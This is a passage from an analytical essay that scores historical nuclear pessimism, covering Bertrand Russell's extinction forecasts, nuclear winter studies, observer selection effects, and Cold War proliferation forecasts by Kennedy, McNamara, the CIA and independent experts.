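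The wording matters more. "Before the end of the present century, unless something quite unforeseeable occurs," Russell wrote, one of three things would have happened:

1. the end of human life, "perhaps of all life on our planet";
2. a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population;
3. a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons of war.

Russell added that he did not know which of these outcomes would happen, or even which was the most likely. He was sure only that the existing system of rival states could not continue. He did not expect the next world war to kill everyone, unless it came later than seemed probable at the time. He feared that if organized states survived that war and went back to improving their weapons, radioactive clouds from the following war might eventually destroy living tissue everywhere. Extinction by 2000 therefore required two world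 wars with an arms race in between, and Russell was not predicting it.

He predicted that one of the three outcomes would occur, but none did. At the end of 2000, about six billion people lived in nearly two hundred independent states. Stefan Schubert, then a researcher at Oxford, called the prediction "quite wrong" in a comment that UnHerd reproduces.

Russell's only defense is that he made an exception for something "quite unforeseeable". UnHerd lists ten candidates, some of them jokes, including the collapse of Soviet communism, the deterrent effect of mutual destruction and the good sense of one Soviet duty officer in 1983. Russell could hardly have foreseen the duty officer, but he could have foreseen that rival states would keep their bombs and not use them, because George Orwell already had. Orwell listed several possibilities in his contribution to the series *Future of Socialism*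 (1947) in the American magazine *Partisan Review*. One, which Russell left out, was that fear of the bomb would be so great "that everyone will refrain from using" it. Orwell thought this the worst possibility of all, since he wrongly expected it to leave the world permanently divided into two or three slave-owning superstates.

It seems fairer to say that the forecast failed than to excuse it by counting any surprise as unforeseeable. On that more generous reading, it could never have failed, because whatever prevented the three outcomes would have surprised someone who thought one of them had to happen.

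Bertrand Russell's Brier score, where lower is better, depends on which event is scored. He wrote in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would bring human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government. Suppose the exception had a 10% chance, so that he gave the three outcomes together 90%. His score for the whole forecast is then 0.81. If he divided the 90% equally, he gave extinction 30%, and his score for extinction alone is 0.09. Treating the sentence as a certain prediction of human extinction by 2000 gives him a score of 1 for a claim he did not make.

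### Russell's later warnings

By 1954, after American tests had shown what hydrogen bombs could do, Russell wanted to frighten people into acting. The BBC proposed including him in a program about three generations. He refused because he had in mind "an exceedingly solemn appeal to mankind to turn back from universal suicide", according to the letter in McMaster University's *Man's Peril, 1954–55* (2019). He got his broadcast on December 23, and more than six million people listened, according to the same book. He ended by asking them to choose between continual progress and death.

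Russell was blunter the next year in his essay *Science and Human Life* (1955). He wrote that if people allowed scientific skill "free scope", the human race would be exterminated in the next war or in one of the two after that, "at any rate at no very distant date". He set this deadline in wars rather than years, and no war between the great powers has begun since, so none has yet counted toward it.

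Russell made his fullest argument in *Has Man a Future?* (1961), beginning with false alarms. American radar operators had mistaken flights of wild birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles, and according to Russell bombers had taken off before anyone noticed the error. He wrote that a fatal mistake was not very probable in any given month, but that over the years of cold war ahead it became "almost a certainty". He then argued that separate states with their own armed forces would sooner or later go to war, and that science would make each war deadlier than the last. He cited the chemist Linus Pauling's estimate that for six billion dollars, a twentieth of the world's yearly arms spending, governments could build enough cobalt bombs to kill everyone on earth. (A cobalt bomb is a hydrogen bomb with a cobalt casing, which would produce long-lasting radioactivity.) He thought the only remedy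 was a world authority that alone held the major weapons.

Russell distinguished the question "can man survive?" from the narrower "can scientific man survive?" He called the early end of scientific man "practically certain" if the anarchy between states persisted, but he did not conclude that mankind would die out. He thought it "not wholly improbable" that a war would leave survivors who had lost all the apparatus of civilization and might take a hundred thousand years to rebuild it. He also said he was not asking merely about the next ten or hundred years, so the forecast no longer had a 1950 deadline.

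The weakest part of this argument is the claim that war must grow ever deadlier. Russell assumed that governments would build whatever science allowed, but no government is known to have built an arsenal of cobalt bombs, which would have been cheap. The total explosive power of the American stockpile peaked in 1960, the year before the book came out, and then fell steeply as the military replaced very large bombs with smaller and more accurate ones, although the number of warheads kept rising for some years.

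In 1961, Russell wrote that nobody knew how a nuclear war would turn out. In a 1967 manuscript, presented in McMaster University's *The Last Essay*, he called it "practically certain" that the next serious war would exterminate the human race. Arsenals had grown between those years, but scientists had not yet described the climate effects that later gave such a claim more support.

| Statement | Event | Condition or deadline | Verdict in December 2026 |
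|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, 1945 | The end of life | "Close at hand" | Failed on any ordinary reading, but hardly a nuclear forecast |
| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government | By the end of the century, barring the unforeseeable | Failed |
| Russell, 1955 | Extinction | Within about three wars, if science has free scope | Undecided |
| Russell, 1961 | The end of scientific civilization | If anarchy between states persists | Undecided |
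| Russell, 1967 | Extinction | If a serious war comes | Undecided |
| Schell, 1982 | Extinction or the abolition of nuclear weapons | Probably "soon" | Failed if "soon" means within forty years |
| McNeill, early 1980s | Extinction, probably | Unless there is global control of the weapons | Undecided |

### The chance of war and the lethality of war

Russell's statements of 1961 and 1967 differ mostly about what a war would do, and much less about whether one would come. Any estimate of extinction through nuclear war combines these two questions:

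P(extinction) = P(war) × P(extinction, given war)

The last term is the lethality of war, meaning the chance that a war would kill everyone if it happened.

Two hypothetical analysts in 1960 estimate the risk of human extinction from an all-out nuclear war before 2001. Adams gives such a war a 40% chance of happening and a 5% chance of causing extinction if it does, while Baker puts these chances at 4% and 50%. Both forecast a 2% chance of extinction, and when none occurs, both get the same excellent Brier score of 0.0004.

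Adams gave forty years of peace a 60% chance and Baker gave it 96%, so a reader who began with even odds between them would move to about 62 to 38 in Baker's favor. Baker also thought a war might well kill everybody, but the peace is not evidence for that opinion. If a third analyst, Clark, had agreed with Baker that the chance of war was 4% but had put its lethality at 5%, both would have given peace the same chance, so no length of peace could show which of them was right about lethality.

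Multiplying the chance of nuclear war by the chance that it would kill everyone gives the risk of extinction from nuclear war only if "war" means the same thing in both terms. A single bomb on one city has practically no chance of causing human extinction, so someone who multiplies the chance that any bomb goes off by the chance that an all-out war would kill everyone will greatly exaggerate the danger.

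The immediate effects of an all-out nuclear war would leave most of the world's people alive. Russell cited a 1958 Pentagon estimate that such a war would kill 160 million Americans, 200 million Soviets and everyone in Western Europe and Britain, in total less than a third of the people then living. Mueller calculates that 2,000 one-megaton explosions would directly demolish less than 5% of the territory of the United States. Predictions of extinction therefore have to rest on later effects, chiefly radiation, cold and hunger.

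### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, two papers in *Science* gave that case its first detailed scientific support. Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan calculated what smoke from burning cities would do to the climate. Soot that rose high enough would absorb sunlight and cool the ground beneath. They found that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after an exchange of several thousand megatons. Even 100 megatons might bring months of frost if they burned enough cities. In the companion paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues concluded that the extinction of *Homo sapiens* could not be excluded.

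Both papers made claims about how deadly a nuclear war would be, and Ehrlich's was hedged. Neither paper estimated the chance of war, so the absence of one does not count against them.

Better models counted against the most extreme results. Turco and colleagues had treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, leaving out the warmth of the oceans and the winds that carry it inland. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a three-dimensional model, and judged the chance of a global apocalypse "vanishingly low". In 1991, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The wells burned for months, but most of the smoke stayed low and soon washed out of the air.

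The theory of nuclear winter regained support in the 2000s, when Alan Robock, Toon and others used modern climate models and found that soot in the upper atmosphere might stay there for years. Scientists have since observed part of this mechanism. After huge forest fires in British Columbia in 2017, sunlight warmed the soot in the smoke, which made the smoke rise from about 12 to 23 kilometers within two months.

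The most cited recent estimate of the death toll from nuclear war comes from Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) in *Nature Food*. They modelled how six quantities of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would affect the climate, and how crops and fisheries would respond. They then calculated how many people the remaining food could support, assuming that international food trade stopped. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion people within two years, and a war between the United States and Russia more than five billion.

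Later studies mostly revise estimates of how much people could do to limit the famine. Yuning Shi and colleagues at Penn State (2025) estimated that a regional nuclear war would cut the world's maize harvest by about 7% and the largest war they modeled by about 80%, but found that farmers could recover part of the loss by switching to faster-maturing varieties. Morgan Rivers and colleagues (2024) argued that continued trade and emergency foods could prevent much of the famine. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022) looked for island refuges and judged that several countries, including Australia and New Zealand, could probably keep feeding their people through a severe nuclear winter.

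Scientists at the American weapons laboratories dispute how much soot would stay in the atmosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos, simulated the fires from a regional nuclear war and found that most of the smoke stayed low enough for rain to remove, so the effect on the climate was small. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the Los Alamos team had modeled a thinly built suburb with too little to burn. A group at Lawrence Livermore under Benjamin Wagman (2020) found that the climate effect depends heavily on how much fuel a city contains, and that fires in dense cities could still cause global cooling. The US National Academies reviewed every step in 2025, from the choice of targets to the effects on society, and found large uncertainties in nearly all of them.

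None of these models predicts extinction. Even in the worst case Xia and colleagues considered, with no trade and little adaptation, roughly a billion people would still have food after two years, many of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Ehrlich's sentence is still true, because no model simulates what happens to the survivors in the decades after a collapse. But Baker's 50% now looks much too high, and Adams's 5% is easier to defend.

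### What survivors can learn from surviving

Nobody could ever record a forecast of human extinction as fulfilled, because only survivors can look back. The resulting bias is called an observer selection effect.

Historians can only ever find that past forecasts of human extinction failed, whether the danger was large or small. If a hundred planets like Earth each invented nuclear weapons in 1945 and then faced a 50% chance of extinction by 2026, about fifty would survive, and their historians would find that every forecast of extinction had failed. If the chance were only 1%, about ninety-nine would survive, and their historians would find the same thing.

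The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom apply this reasoning to natural disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005). They argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years gives a false sense of security about how rare planet-sterilizing events are. Even if such events struck a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the only observers would be on planets that had escaped them.

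Tegmark and Bostrom found a way around the problem for cosmic events. If a planet's chance of surviving for a time *t* is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters, then a short τ means that most observers should live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached their part of space. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilizing events happen no more often than about once in a billion years. They add that the limit does not in general apply to disasters of human origin, such as nuclear annihilation. The ages of planets provide no evidence about the nuclear danger, which began in 1945.

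Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how much such a bias hides. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens and Q the chance that observers survive it. Among planets that still have observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the share is about 9%, so survivors who trusted their own history would badly underestimate the danger. If everyone always survives, the share is 50% and their estimate would be correct.

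How much survivorship bias hides the risk of nuclear war depends on how lethal the war would be. Adams puts the chance of war (P) at 40% and the chance that humanity survives it (Q) at 95%. A war would then have occurred on 38.8% of the planets that still have people, so the bias barely changes the observed rate. A limited nuclear war that destroyed a few cities would leave billions of witnesses. Its absence since 1945 is therefore ordinary evidence against pessimism, and a pessimist cannot explain it away by saying that no one would have survived to record a war. The bias is somewhat larger if one counts people instead of planets, because a terrible war would leave fewer people to look back, but it is strong only if war would kill nearly everyone.

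Some philosophers think survival is good evidence even about extinction. John Leslie imagined a prisoner facing a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but should still suspect that they meant to miss. Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues on related grounds that the supposed bias should not stop people from learning from their survival in the usual way.

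The objection seems right. Someone alive in 1945 could have worked out that humanity was about twice as likely to survive to 2026 if the risk of extinction was 1% than if it was 50%. If that person initially considered the two risk levels equally likely, humanity's survival should move them to about 66 to 34 in favor of the lower one. The imaginary historians can make the same calculation if they include the planets that have no historians.

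Failed forecasts of human extinction do not each count as separate evidence, because they all concern the same event. A thousand misses and no hits would show that a weather forecaster is bad at the job, but such a record does not show this about forecasters of extinction, because nobody would survive to see a correct forecast. Survival is also weak evidence against a low estimate of the risk. Adams and Baker both put the risk at 2%, and someone who began by thinking 2% and zero equally likely should now favor zero by only about 50.5% to 49.5%.

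## Predictions that nuclear weapons would spread

Predictions of proliferation are the easiest part of nuclear pessimism to score. A scorer can count the new nuclear states, and many forecasters named both the countries and the year. People would also have been around to see either outcome, whereas nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction. One forecaster's predictions can also provide several outcomes to check, since a person who named eight future nuclear states could be right about three of them. The eight cases are not fully independent, because one country's bomb can lead a neighbor to build its own, but they are still better evidence of a forecaster's judgment than one peaceful decade.

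Most of the difficulty in scoring these forecasts comes from confusing capability with intent. Many forecasters wrote about what countries could do, and later readers took them to mean what countries would do. Some people at the time saw no difference. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a survey of six decades of these forecasts, quotes the British politician Denis Healey, later defence secretary, who wrote in March 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation to make atomic weapons "once it has acquired the physical ability to do so". This was doubtful even then, because Canada had not built a bomb, although two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, reckoned it had been able to since 1957.

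### Kennedy's two forecasts

John F. Kennedy made the most famous proliferation forecast twice, in different words. He first made it as a presidential candidate, while criticizing the government for having fewer than a hundred people working on disarmament. In *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York and Los Angeles*, Kennedy (1960) said there were indications that "ten, fifteen, or twenty nations will have a nuclear capacity," including China, by the end of the next presidential term in 1964. He attributed this to "new inventions," probably meaning the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium that was in the news that month.

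If "capacity" means having the bomb, Kennedy was badly wrong, because only five states had it at the end of 1964. If it means being able to build one, the answer depends on how soon. By Beaton and Maddox's dates, at most seven states could have built a bomb by the end of 1964, and the number would have reached ten in 1966. The loosest reading counts any state with the resources to build a bomb within another ten years. American intelligence estimated in 1963 that there were twelve such states, which would make Kennedy right.

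As president he was more careful. On March 21, 1963, a reporter asked whether he still had any hope of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful," there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

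This second forecast describes a clearer and more serious event, because he was now talking about states that had the weapons. But he replaced "will" with "may" and added a condition. There were six nuclear states at the end of 1970, counting Israel, and seven at the end of 1975, counting India, both far below his numbers. As with Snow's forecast, a scorer has to decide whether the partial test ban, which came less than five months later, counts as the success he meant. If it does, the forecast is void. Otherwise it failed, but the penalty is small because he hedged. Reading "may" as a 30% chance gives a Brier score of 0.09.

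Later accounts tend to make the forecast stronger. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004), a review of declassified American documents, keeps the "might" but leaves out the condition. Yusuf writes that Kennedy foresaw 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but Kennedy's figure included the four that already existed.

### What American intelligence expected

Analysts in Washington wrote secret forecasts of the same events before and after Kennedy spoke. The most formal were the National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgments by the American intelligence agencies. The National Security Archive has published the first ten years of the estimates on proliferation.

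According to Yusuf's summary of the 1957 estimate, the agencies judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each produce nuclear weapons within ten years from their own resources, and that Canada was the least inclined to do so. They expected Japan to start a weapons program but to proceed slowly. They ranked China, Israel and Australia last because each would need major foreign help to make even one weapon in that time. France tested a bomb in 1960, China tested one in 1964, and Israel probably had one by 1967, so two of the three states that built a bomb in that decade came from the lowest-ranked group. The analysts were right about foreign help, though, since the Soviet Union had helped China and France had helped Israel.

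By September 1960 the agencies thought Sweden and West Germany were each six to eight years from a bomb. They listed seven more Western countries that could build one but showed no interest. They correctly expected China's first test between 1962 and 1964, but in 1962 they said it might instead come several years after 1963.

The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963) is the most instructive estimate, because its analysts judged capability and intent separately for each country. They calculated that a program to make one or two simple bombs a year would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion, or very roughly $1.5 billion to $2 billion in today's money. Many governments could afford that, but the analysts concluded that politics and military needs would probably matter more than wealth or skill in determining which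 countries built a bomb.

They named eight countries that had the resources to develop nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them within ten years. They believed that "only Communist China has actually started a weapons program" and that Israel would probably try to make a weapon within several years unless outsiders deterred it. They thought that Canada, Italy and Japan were unlikely to build a bomb, that West Germany would keep to peaceful work for the next few years, and that India would probably not respond to a Chinese test by starting a weapons program. They were uncertain about Sweden. Ten years later, China and Israel had the bomb and the other six did not, although India tested one eleven months after that.

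So the eight were not a list of countries that the CIA expected to go nuclear. For years historians could not see all the names. Lavoy, working from a censored copy, presumed that they were the eight that the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, had given Kennedy that February. The fuller copy that the CIA released in 2026 includes Canada and Italy, which were not on McNamara's list, and leaves out Australia and South Africa, which were.

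After China's nuclear test in October 1964, the agencies' analysts thought India was the only new state likely to develop nuclear weapons and expected no "widespread proliferation" over the next decade, according to a summary by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. In January 1966 they again singled out India. They also thought that Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the countries most likely to want the bomb in the next ten years, but that each would need a good deal of outside help. India tested in 1974, and Pakistan and South Africa later built bombs. Lavoy points out that the analysts underestimated South Africa, which made six largely on its own. Egypt gave up, so three of the four countries the analysts named went on to develop nuclear weapons.

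### Forecasts from outside government

Independent experts were usually more pessimistic. In 1960 three scientists writing for the National Planning Association, a private American research group, used measures of industrial and technical strength to work out which countries could make a bomb. They found that twelve could produce two to four plutonium weapons within five years. Yusuf thinks this study and its 1961 update were the only forecasts of the period with an explicit method. But industrial strength turned out to be a poor guide. Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Switzerland were in the top group. Israel, which was already building the reactor for its bomb, is not among the 26 countries in the three groups that Yusuf reproduces.

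Beaton and Maddox did better in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1962) because they listed each country's mood alongside its capability. They gave the year when each of ten countries could first build a bomb, from 1957 for Canada to 1971 for Australia. They judged that the mood favored nuclear weapons only in China and West Germany, and that West Germany was looking for an arrangement with its allies. They cited India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as countries that could build a bomb but had chosen not to, and they expected this restraint to last. It lasted in Sweden and Canada but not in India and Israel. The two optimists were right that capability alone does not determine whether a country builds a bomb, but they put too much trust in what governments said they wanted.

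The table compares these forecasts with three others from the period. It includes only countries that did not yet have the bomb, except for France, which tested its first one in the year of the National Planning Association's study.

| Forecast | What it claimed | Countries named | Built a bomb in the period | Ever built one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence estimate, 1957 (top group) | Could build one within 10 years | 3 | 1 | 1 |
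| National Planning Association, 1960 (top group) | Could build one within 5 years | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Beaton and Maddox, 1962 | Could build one by a given year, the last being 1971 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Might acquire one within 10 years | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| CIA, June 1963 | Could build one within 10 years | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Intelligence estimate, 1966 | Likely to start a weapons program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
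| Beaton, 1966 | Might join between 1975 and 1985 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| CIA study, 1975 | Had the potential and the incentive | 10 | No deadline | 2 |

Four of the eight forecasts are about what countries could do, so the last two columns do not show whether those four were right. For these forecasts, the columns show the result of reading "could" as "would".

### McNamara's eight countries

McNamara's memorandum to Kennedy of February 12, 1963, is the forecast best suited to close scoring because he named the countries, gave a deadline and included a rough measure of intent. He thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years, and that many others could follow because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. Lavoy reproduces his assessment of each country's motivation.

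| Country | Motivation, according to McNamara | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | Moderate to high | Built a bomb by about 1967 |
| West Germany | Moderate | Never built one |
| Sweden | Unclear | Never built one |
| India | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Australia | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
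| South Africa | Not rated | Built its first around 1980 |

Two of the eight countries on McNamara's list built a bomb within the forecast's ten years, and India did so fifteen months after that period ended. Four of the eight eventually built one. The later nuclear states missing from the list are Pakistan and North Korea. Neither was close to a bomb in 1973, so omitting them was hardly a fault in a forecast for that year.

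This is a respectable result for a forecast with a reputation as a false alarm. Roughly 110 states had no nuclear weapons in 1963, and six of them have built a bomb since. McNamara's list of eight included four of those six, while eight states drawn at random would on average have included fewer than one. He had a good idea of which countries might build the bomb but expected too many of them to do it too soon.

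McNamara's ratings of motivation also deserve more attention than the count of eight countries. A reader who took all eight as certain to build a bomb by 1973 would have an average Brier score of 0.75. Giving each country a 25% chance, the share that did build one, improves the score to 0.19. A reader who followed the motivation column and gave China 90%, Israel 60%, West Germany 40% and the other five 10% each would score about 0.05. These percentages are invented, and hindsight makes it easy to choose good ones, but the order of the countries is McNamara's. Almost everything useful in the forecast was in the ratings of motivation, which the press and the public never saw.

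### Beaton's list and the CIA's list

The Chinese test made Beaton a pessimist. In *Must the Bomb Spread?* (1966) he suggested that eight states could join the nuclear powers between 1975 and 1985: Canada, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Italy, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa. Only South Africa had done so by 1985. Pakistan probably did a year or two after that, and the other six never built a bomb. Beaton expected another sixteen states, from Finland to Indonesia, to join by 1995, which would have brought the total to 32, but none of the sixteen has built a bomb.

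Beaton allowed that arms control agreements might change this course, and governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. A lenient scorer could therefore call his forecast void. But he had little basis for his numbers, and Yusuf calls the figure of 32 little more than conjecture. Four years before the forecast, Beaton had described Canada and Switzerland as hostile to having national nuclear forces. China's bomb gave Switzerland much less reason to want one than it gave India.

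India's test in 1974 had a similar effect on the CIA. A year later its analysts named ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. They thought policy could at most "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Three states have built bombs since then, and the list included two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, but not North Korea.

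It would be too harsh to count the other eight as errors. Taiwan and South Korea had secret weapons programs in the 1970s, Libya later bought equipment and a bomb design on the black market, and Iran worked on a weapon around 2000. The CIA had found countries with a real interest in the bomb, but its analysts were wrong to think so little could be done about it.

### The direction of the errors

Yusuf concludes from his survey that forecasters expected too many nuclear states too soon, and that independent experts exaggerated more than the intelligence agencies did. He calculates that there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers when he wrote in 2009 if every country that anyone had once considered a top suspect had built a bomb. He names Sweden, Japan and West Germany as the most obvious mistakes.

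He also finds that every state that built the bomb had appeared on somebody's list beforehand. This is less impressive because the lists were long, and forecasters who name enough countries will miss very few. The forecasts in the table above and the lower groups that went with them name 36 countries, six of which have built a bomb. These forecasters all missed North Korea, which became a suspect only later.

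Some of the errors were optimistic. In 1946 American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In August 1949 the CIA repeated that mid-1953 was the most likely date, and the Soviet Union tested its bomb five days after the agency circulated the report. The 1957 analysts thought China would take more than ten years, and it took seven. These mistakes bear on the charge of alarmism because, if the agencies had simply been in the habit of exaggerating threats, we would expect them to have predicted the bombs of the United States' two most dangerous rivals too early.

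Yusuf exaggerates when he says that intelligence "completely missed" China's progress, since the estimates of 1960 and 1963 both allowed for a test in 1964. But the 1963 analysts were partly lucky. They dated the test by working out when a small reactor could supply enough plutonium, whereas the bomb that China exploded contained enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected China to have before 1966. A forecast with the right date can earn a good Brier score even if it is wrong about how the event will come about.

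Part of the apparent error over India comes from the way Yusuf scores it. He lists 1967–68 as the date American analysts projected in 1963 for India's first test, which makes them six or seven years too early. The CIA estimated that India would need four to five years *after a decision to go ahead*, but it gave no date for a test and thought that decision unlikely while Jawaharlal Nehru was prime minister. Adding those years to 1963 produces Yusuf's date, but it turns a capability forecast into a failed prediction. Yusuf appears to make the same mistake he criticizes in most forecasters, failing to separate what a country can do from what it wants to do.

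The estimates are also hard to reconcile with his claim that no forecaster disputed that the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable. Their analysts expected no widespread proliferation for ten years and explained country by country why most governments would hold back, so they do not seem to have thought the spread was inevitable. The claim fits Healey, and Beaton in 1966, much better. It also fits a later period, since Lavoy reports that in 1982 the agencies wrote about the spread as more a question of when than of whether.

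### Pelopidas on the idea of proliferation

Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, blames the word "proliferation" for leading so many capable people to expect nuclear weapons to spread more than they did. Biologists used the word for the multiplication of cells, including cancer cells, and Wohlstetter, the RAND analyst, applied it to nuclear weapons in 1961. Pelopidas argues that the metaphor brought three assumptions with it: that the bomb is a kind of disease, that the ability to build it leads to building it, and that each new nuclear state sets off others. People who think in these terms overlook that governments, unlike cells, have to decide, usually more than once.

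His best evidence concerns the second assumption. Even on the most pessimistic count, only 39 states have ever taken steps toward nuclear weapons, about a fifth of UN members. Of those that wanted the bomb at some time, ten got it and 28 gave up. More states dropped their nuclear activities after acquiring a research reactor than before, the opposite of what one would expect if having the technology led states to seek the bomb.

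Pelopidas also thinks that experts remember the states that surprised them by building a bomb and forget the larger number that surprised them by stopping. President F. W. de Klerk announced in 1993 that South Africa had dismantled its arsenal, but intelligence agencies remained suspicious long after inspectors had finished their work. When American troops found no nuclear weapons in Iraq in 2003, some experts suggested that the weapons had gone to Syria.

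Pelopidas is less convincing on chain reactions. It would be more accurate to say that they happen but are short. American analysts did take the idea to extremes. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt sketched a chain that started with India and Pakistan, ran through Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Egypt, Syria, Libya and Israel, and might even reach Brazil and Argentina. The actual chain stopped at Pakistan. Pelopidas adds the telling example of Egypt, which gave up its nuclear ambitions around 1970, when its position against Israel was getting worse and Israel's program was becoming better known. But China's bomb did much to persuade India to develop one, and India's test made Pakistan speed up its own work. That chain includes three of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons.

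He also counts Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as nuclear states that disarmed in the 1990s. This overstates how many nuclear states disarmed, because Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the missiles in those countries.

The proliferation metaphor probably had less influence inside the government than Pelopidas suggests. The analysts of 1963 put the word "proliferation" in their title but still wrote that political decisions would determine whether nuclear weapons spread. The idea of an automatic process did take hold in the numbers that reached the public, which included no judgment of countries' intent.

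### Whether policy prevented the spread

A serious defense of the pessimists is that governments acted on their warnings. Kennedy offered his forecast as an argument for the test ban. In 1965 Gilpatric's committee told President Johnson that a major American effort had "promise of success in halting or retarding" the spread, according to the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*. Lavoy thinks the spread slowed considerably because Johnson made the problem a priority. If so, the forecasts described a real danger that policy removed.

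Taiwan and South Korea are the strongest evidence for this view. Both depended on the United States for their security, both tried to get the bomb in the 1970s, and both stopped after Washington threatened to withdraw its support. American guarantees probably held back others as well. In 1960 the intelligence agencies predicted that European countries would resist the temptation to build a bomb as long as they could rely on American protection. The condition held, and the prediction came true.

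Mueller answers that few governments wanted nuclear weapons in the first place, so the states that signed the treaties were mostly giving up something they had already decided against. The 1963 estimate supports him. Before anyone had signed the test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the CIA judged Canada, Italy and Japan unlikely to build a bomb, so neither treaty can explain why they were unlikely to build one.

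The Kennedy administration proposed a jointly run Atlantic nuclear force, partly so that West Germany would not want its own. The force was never created, and West Germany still did not build a bomb, which suggests that the force was not needed to prevent one. Pelopidas raises a similar doubt about security guarantees, since Britain and France built bombs despite having one and many countries without a guarantee never tried. A guarantee is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary to keep a country from building a bomb, but guarantees may still have made a difference in West Germany, Japan and South Korea.

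Gilpatric's committee also thought other countries were unlikely to abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race. The race continued for about twenty more years, and nearly all other countries abstained. The prediction had no deadline, but the committee clearly overestimated how much the superpowers' example mattered to other governments.

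The two explanations overlap more than either side admits. In 1985 American analysts concluded that governments in the developing world had felt weaker incentives to build the bomb than people once thought, which is close to Mueller's view. They also found that over the previous decade the costs of building one had risen and the expected benefits had fallen, partly because the superpowers and other suppliers had worked together to control nuclear exports. A government can lack interest in the bomb because an ally protects it or because suppliers have made the project slow and expensive, and in those cases low demand is partly a result of policy.

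However, policy excuses a failed forecast only if it changed after the forecast was made. American guarantees to West Germany, Italy and Japan were already in place in 1963, so anyone who expected those countries to build a bomb misjudged how well the guarantees worked. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the pressure on Taiwan and South Korea came later, so they are a fair defense of Kennedy's forecast and, in part, of Beaton's.

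Even so, later policy cannot account for the whole shortfall. Kennedy spoke of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and there were seven, so policy would have had to stop at least eight countries in twelve years. But three months after he spoke, US intelligence agencies could find only eight countries, besides the four that already had nuclear weapons, that would be able to build and deliver them by 1973. Three of the eight went ahead anyway, which left only five that policy could have stopped. Most of the range Kennedy gave was therefore too high from the start. Later policy probably kept the number of nuclear states down by a few. Taiwan and South Korea are the clearest cases, and Sweden is a possible one. Sweden gave up its weapons research, after years of work, around the time it signed the treaty in 1968, but its governing party was also deeply divided over the bomb.

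### Which forecasts are still open

The deadlines have passed for all the dated forecasts that nuclear weapons would spread. The undated forecasts are still open, with some recent evidence supporting them and some counting against them.

SIPRI counted nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026. The newest is North Korea, which first tested a weapon in October 2006, and the twenty years since are the longest the world has gone without a new nuclear state. In 2004 a United Nations panel warned that the erosion of the treaty system could soon become irreversible and lead to a "cascade of proliferation". North Korea tested two years later, but no cascade followed. In 2009 Yusuf, who had studied the errors in earlier forecasts, correctly predicted modest proliferation at most by 2020, no large chain reactions in Asia, and a nuclear world that might look much like that of 2009.

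Iran is the country most likely to build nuclear weapons next. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies assessed that it was not building one. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors are still shut out of the bombed sites, so nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much of that uranium is usable. To use the 1963 distinction between capability and intent, outsiders know roughly what Iran could do but little about what it plans to do.

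If Iran tested a bomb, the CIA's 1975 list, which set no deadline, would have a third success after half a century. The test would not make Beaton's forecast correct, because he did not name Iran, or McNamara's, because his deadline passed in 1973. It would bring the number of nuclear-armed states to ten, the number Kennedy feared for 1970.

South Korea is also on the 1975 list. In 2025 polling, about three quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, and its industry could probably build one within a few years. The government has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still relies on the United States. The agencies wrote in 1960 that allies would hold back while they trusted American protection. They did not predict what allies would do if they stopped trusting it, and no major ally has yet tested this.

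## Probabilities of war given by officials, expert panels and the public

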